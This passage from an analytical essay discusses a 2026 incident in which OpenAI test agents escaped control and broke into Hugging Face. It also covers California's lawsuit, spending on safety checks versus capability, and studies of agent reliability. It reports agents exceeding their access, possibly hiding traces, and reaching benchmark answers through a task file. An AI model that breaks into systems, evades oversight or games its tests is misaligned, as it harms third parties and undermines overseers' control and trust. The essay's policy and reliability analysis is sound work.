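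The events of 2026 are better evidence, and they are roughly what someone who believed in continuity would have predicted. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. The public reaction was strong for harm on that scale. Federal and state officials opened inquiries, and a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that by mid-September OpenAI was introducing a new internal process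 for reporting safety issues.

But people can only count the incidents that somebody notices. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, so the total alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the agents are. If later agents hide their traces better, the number of known incidents could fall while the real number rises.

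A warning also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the worst damage an agent could do grows tenfold each year. A company that takes six months to respond to a warning then faces a danger about three times as large as the one it was warned about. If it takes two years, the danger is 100 times as large. The continuity hypothesis can be true in both cases, but it gives little protection in the second. OpenAI shut down the research models 58 days after its first recorded warning.

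Cotra mainly worried that the danger would first appear inside AI companies. They might use their best AI mostly to speed up their own research and deploy powerful systems outside only later, without the public having seen a gradual build-up. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expects AI to learn much of what it needs through real use. The July incident fits parts of both views. It began inside a company, as Cotra feared, and one of the models involved was not yet public, but the harm was small enough to learn from, as Narayanan expected.

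Narayanan also told Cotra that he would consider slowing down if more capable AI began to favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, where he thought the world was then "in a pretty good place". Seventeen months later, he and Kapoor wrote that advances in agents might plausibly upset that balance, and that the matter was urgent although they could not yet be certain. He had also said that his views would change substantially if companies rapidly gave AI systems broad authority over their own work. Outsiders can't check whether this is happening without better access to information from inside the companies, and he and Cotra both wanted rules to provide that access.

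### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Like Nguyen and colleagues, the state rejects talk of "rogue" AI. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation.

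The state relies on two areas of law. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which could include misleading statements about safety. The law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. He also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

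The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the court counted every person misled by a statement about safety, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Profits are harder to calculate because the attack happened during a test, and the court would have to decide which of OpenAI's earnings came from testing its models carelessly.

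The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

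If other laboratories have the same problem, it may be a hard one, or they may all have been careless. Courts don't always excuse a company for being no worse than its competitors. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losses in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios. The case didn't involve nuisance or unfair competition, so it can't settle this one, but OpenAI may have to show that it took the available precautions, not only that others had the same problem.

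A ruling could settle whether OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading. The court would compare those statements with what the company's staff were doing, and would not need to decide why the agents behaved as they did. A ruling could also settle whether careless testing of AI can be a public nuisance. If it can, a state could ask a court to make a developer fix its testing before agents attack another company. A trial court's decision would not bind other courts, but a decision on appeal could.

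The evidence from the case could matter as much as the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly everything known about the incident comes from three published accounts and a conference briefing, and that METR's investigators did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain records showing which precautions OpenAI considered, who rejected them and why. Those records could show whether an ordinary security team would have prevented the break-in. So far, the two sides in the dispute over its cause have had to argue that question from incomplete accounts.

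The court can't determine whether the same precautions would contain a more capable model. If it orders OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards, they may be out of date within a year or two. It could instead order the company to show, before each round of tests, that its safeguards are adequate for the models involved. OpenAI would then have to produce something close to a safety case, and someone independent would have to be able to judge it.

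## Money for checks compared with money for capability

If a court made OpenAI justify its safeguards before each round of tests, the company would have to pay people to write the justification, then wait for an independent judgment. According to the priority claim, the next unit of money does more good spent on checks like this than on capability. Two kinds of investor face this choice differently. A developer such as OpenAI, or a cloud company such as Amazon, decides how much to spend on building stronger models. A hospital or a shop decides which model to rent and what precautions to take with it. The shop can't redirect Amazon's money to testing, and by the time it chooses a model, the developer has already paid to build it. So the claim could be right about only one of the two groups.

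### What developers spend

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and some of the total is unrelated to data centres. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives expected spending of $745 billion for 2026 alone. Even this figure overstates spending on capability, because data centres also run existing models for customers.

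Spending on checks is much harder to count, since most of it is part of other budgets. A developer may count the engineer who limits an agent's access under security, and a bank may count the clerk who reads its letters under ordinary wages. The best-known estimate, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020. It leaves out most of the trials, backups and human review that the common-sense argument recommends. But even if the figure for 2026 were 100 times as large, it would be $5 billion, less than 1% of $745 billion.

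Spending far more on capability than on checks doesn't prove the priority claim. A family that spends 1,000 times as much on its house as on smoke alarms may already have all the alarms it needs. Developers can also argue that spending on capability improves safety, because better models make fewer mistakes.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed test of that reply is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan. They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They turned four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power into twelve measures of reliability.

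| Group | Measure | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the agent succeed every time, or fail every time, on the same task? |
| | Types of action | Does it take the same kinds of steps each time? |
| | Order of actions | Does it take them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Does it use similar amounts of time and money? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does it cope when a tool crashes or times out? |
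| | Environment | Does it cope when data arrive in a different format? |
| | Prompt | Does it cope when someone rewords the request? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Is it right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence? |
| | Discrimination | Is its confidence higher on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong? |
| | Brier score | How far is its confidence from the actual results, overall? |
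| Safety | Compliance | On what share of tasks does it break no rules? |
| | Harm severity | How bad are the violations when it does break one? |

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks, such as changing a booking, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

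Most of the measures separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other succeeds 60% of the time on every task and scores 0.04. A firm can give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it can't do this with the second.

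Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores and breaks down the average.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.7% | 80.0% |
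| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 67% | 99% |

The least accurate agent is almost as consistent as the most accurate one because an agent that fails every time also counts as consistent. Overall reliability averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It sensibly leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster, but the headline result therefore omits one of the largest improvements. The most accurate agent broke a rule on about 1% of tasks, compared with 33% for the least accurate, though the exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the judging.

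The failure to improve at discrimination matters more to a buyer than the average does. A firm wants to send an agent's doubtful answers to a human reviewer and let the rest through. With a discrimination score of 0.54, the agent's confidence is hardly better than chance at identifying the doubtful ones, so the firm has to choose which answers to review by the stakes of each case or at random.

The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were, because a mistake in its formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five attempts did not all agree. Readers spotted the error, and the team corrected it. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers, in one case because the file describing each task contained the answer, and blocked that access. The main finding held after both corrections.

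### Whether accuracy will make reliability unimportant

A model that never made a mistake would automatically be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues say no current model is close to that point on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a post on the first version of the paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day makes ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, one a day at 99.9%, and one every 100 days at 99.999%.

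They also give reasons why they might be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled on it before running the experiments. Reliability may also be improving fast, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their first results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

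METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports a more hopeful view. The length of task that models complete half the time has grown at about the same rate as the length they complete 80% of the time, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. If so, models become reliable at a given task some time after they can first do it, but that delay doesn't keep growing. An unattended agent needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 80%, and METR has not measured the trend at 99%, which would take many more tasks.

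### Later tests on newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and software checked whether the company's records ended up correct.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks on which all 20 attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
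| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra succeed about equally often on average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeds on every attempt at well over twice as many tasks. A buyer who compared only average success rates would miss this difference. From OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of tasks completed on every attempt rose by 35. In this comparison, reliability improved faster than accuracy, the opposite of the Princeton team's finding.

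The newer models' failures also seem less harmful. Li and colleagues sorted each failed attempt by its main fault. Wrong changes to the records, such as updating the wrong customer, were the main fault in 27.8% of failures by OpenAI's o3-pro, released in 2025, and 1.9% of failures by GPT-6 Astra. Since o3-pro failed on about 81% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra on about 42%, that is roughly 22 of every 100 attempts by o3-pro and fewer than one in 100 by GPT-6 Astra. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from not recovering after a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. These can also do harm, because an agent sometimes carries on as if the step had worked.

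A consistent model also makes a local trial more useful. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on all 20 attempts at only about one task in 3,500. It did so on nearly half the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, which a firm can find by repeating its trial cases. Twenty successes in a row on a task are still weak evidence for serious work, because the failure rate on that task could be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three.

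In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of 18 models on much easier questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped each question with three close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of the groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

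These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People who answered the original question in each group, using only pen and paper, were right 90.8% of the time, and the best models beat that on a single try. Among 12 of the models, the share of groups with all 16 answers right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so choosing a better model can make answers much more reliable.

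The best agents still fail fairly often on harder tasks. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* reports a November 2026 study of 12 models and 53,100 runs, in which the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten. It also reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts, but that is an average across all 12 models and doesn't show the rate for the best ones.

More capable models can also find faults that people miss. Claude found hundreds of bugs while proving that software libraries would not crash. The same skill helps attackers, and OpenAI's agents used it against Hugging Face. Greater capability therefore does improve safety in some ways, especially by leading agents to break fewer rules and make fewer wrong changes. But it doesn't reliably produce an agent that can tell when it is about to fail, and it increases the damage an agent could do with too much access.

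### What buyers have gained so far

The most quoted figure on what organisations gain from buying AI is that 95% of pilots bring no measurable return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. The report drew on a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. It estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular kind of work, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use with a lasting benefit that users or executives had noticed.

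On those figures, one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The other 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed them. The sample was small and not random. NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it had an interest in the report's advice to buy agents that learn from feedback.

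Larger surveys published in 2026 also found modest returns. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, released in January 2026, 56% said AI had neither raised revenue nor cut costs, and 12% said it had done both. These answers are mostly about older models. They are also executives' impressions, and in METR's first trial experienced developers badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

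None of these surveys shows whether the disappointed firms needed a stronger model, better checks or a different task. A failed pilot isn't always a waste. If a firm runs 20 pilots at $50,000 each, stops 19 of them and saves $2 million a year from the last, it recovers the $1 million it spent on all 20 in six months. The 19 cancelled pilots worked as simple checks, and the firm would have wasted money if it had rolled out a tool that failed its trial or had never compared the tool with its existing method.

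### Backups or a better model

Suppose a firm's agent makes ten errors a month, each costing $50,000, for a total of $500,000. The firm could pay for a better model that makes half as many errors, or for backups that recover 95% of each loss.

| What the firm buys | Monthly loss that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 |
| Better model | $250,000 |
| Backups | $25,000 |
| Both | $12,500 |

The backups save $475,000 a month and the better model $250,000, so the firm should buy the backups first unless they cost far more. Once it has them, the better model prevents only another $12,500 of losses a month. If that model costs an extra $20,000 a month, it is no longer worth buying, though it would have been a bargain without the backups. The priority claim is strongest here because the errors are costly, the firm can undo nearly all of the damage, and it has not yet bought a cheap precaution.

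The ranking can reverse if the firm can't recover the losses. A backup does nothing about customer records that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Let u be the share of losses that nobody can recover, r the share of each remaining loss that backups restore, and h the share of errors that the better model prevents. Backups save more if

r × (1 − u) > h.

With r at 95% and h at 50%, the backups and the better model save the same amount when u is about 47%. If six of the ten errors are leaks, the backups save $190,000 a month and the better model still saves $250,000. The firm should still look for another simple check before paying for the model. Removing the agent's access to customer records, if its task doesn't need them, might prevent all six leaks at almost no cost.

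The ranking also reverses when the weaker model can't do the job. If a model can't translate a language, checking its work won't change that. If a stronger model could do work worth $600,000 a month, with no new errors, it would bring the firm $850,000 in all, compared with $475,000 from the backups. A buyer who thinks only about preventing losses will therefore undervalue capability, and people have tended to underestimate how quickly models become able to do new jobs.

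### When each makes the other worth more

In the example with ten errors, the better model and the backups are partly substitutes, because both reduce the same losses. Defenders of spending on capability often reply that the two are complements in practice, meaning that each is worth more when the firm has the other.

Suppose the stronger model can also reorganise the firm's databases, a job worth $200,000 a month, but makes five errors a month. At $50,000 each, the errors cost $250,000, so the firm would lose money by giving it the job. With backups, the errors cost $12,500 in total, and the firm gains $187,500. The firm needs both the stronger model and the backups to make this gain, since the old model couldn't do the job.

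This reply is right about much of the work people now want agents to do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does without human review, the more reliable it has to be, and they suggest that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent out of a test environment. A firm that can check an agent well can therefore give it more valuable work. But that is a reason to buy both, and no reason to put off the cheaper one. The firm with the databases would lose $50,000 for each month it ran the stronger model on that job before setting up backups.

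### The developer's next dollar

Delaying a release to run checks may cost a developer far more than the testers' wages. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, four more weeks of testing would cost $400 million in postponed or lost sales, even if the testers cost only $2 million. This helps explain why wealthy companies still cut tests short.

A bigger safety budget may change little unless the people who spend it can also delay a release. With that power, they would need little money compared with what is spent on data centres. One thousandth of $745 billion is $745 million, about 15 times the 80,000 Hours estimate of safety spending in 2020. Diverting that amount would barely affect the developers. Its first uses, such as isolating test environments and paying outside testers, would probably do more good, by preventing harm, than a tiny addition to computing capacity.

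That judgement weakens as the amount grows. The number of people who can examine a model well is limited, so a sudden $100 billion would probably pay for a lot of poor work. Stronger models may also bring large benefits in medicine or science, and a developer's accounts won't show all of those benefits or all of the harm. Nobody has measured the benefits or the harm well enough to say at what point another dollar for checks would do less good than another dollar for capability, but the case for moving the first few hundred million dollars doesn't depend on knowing that point.
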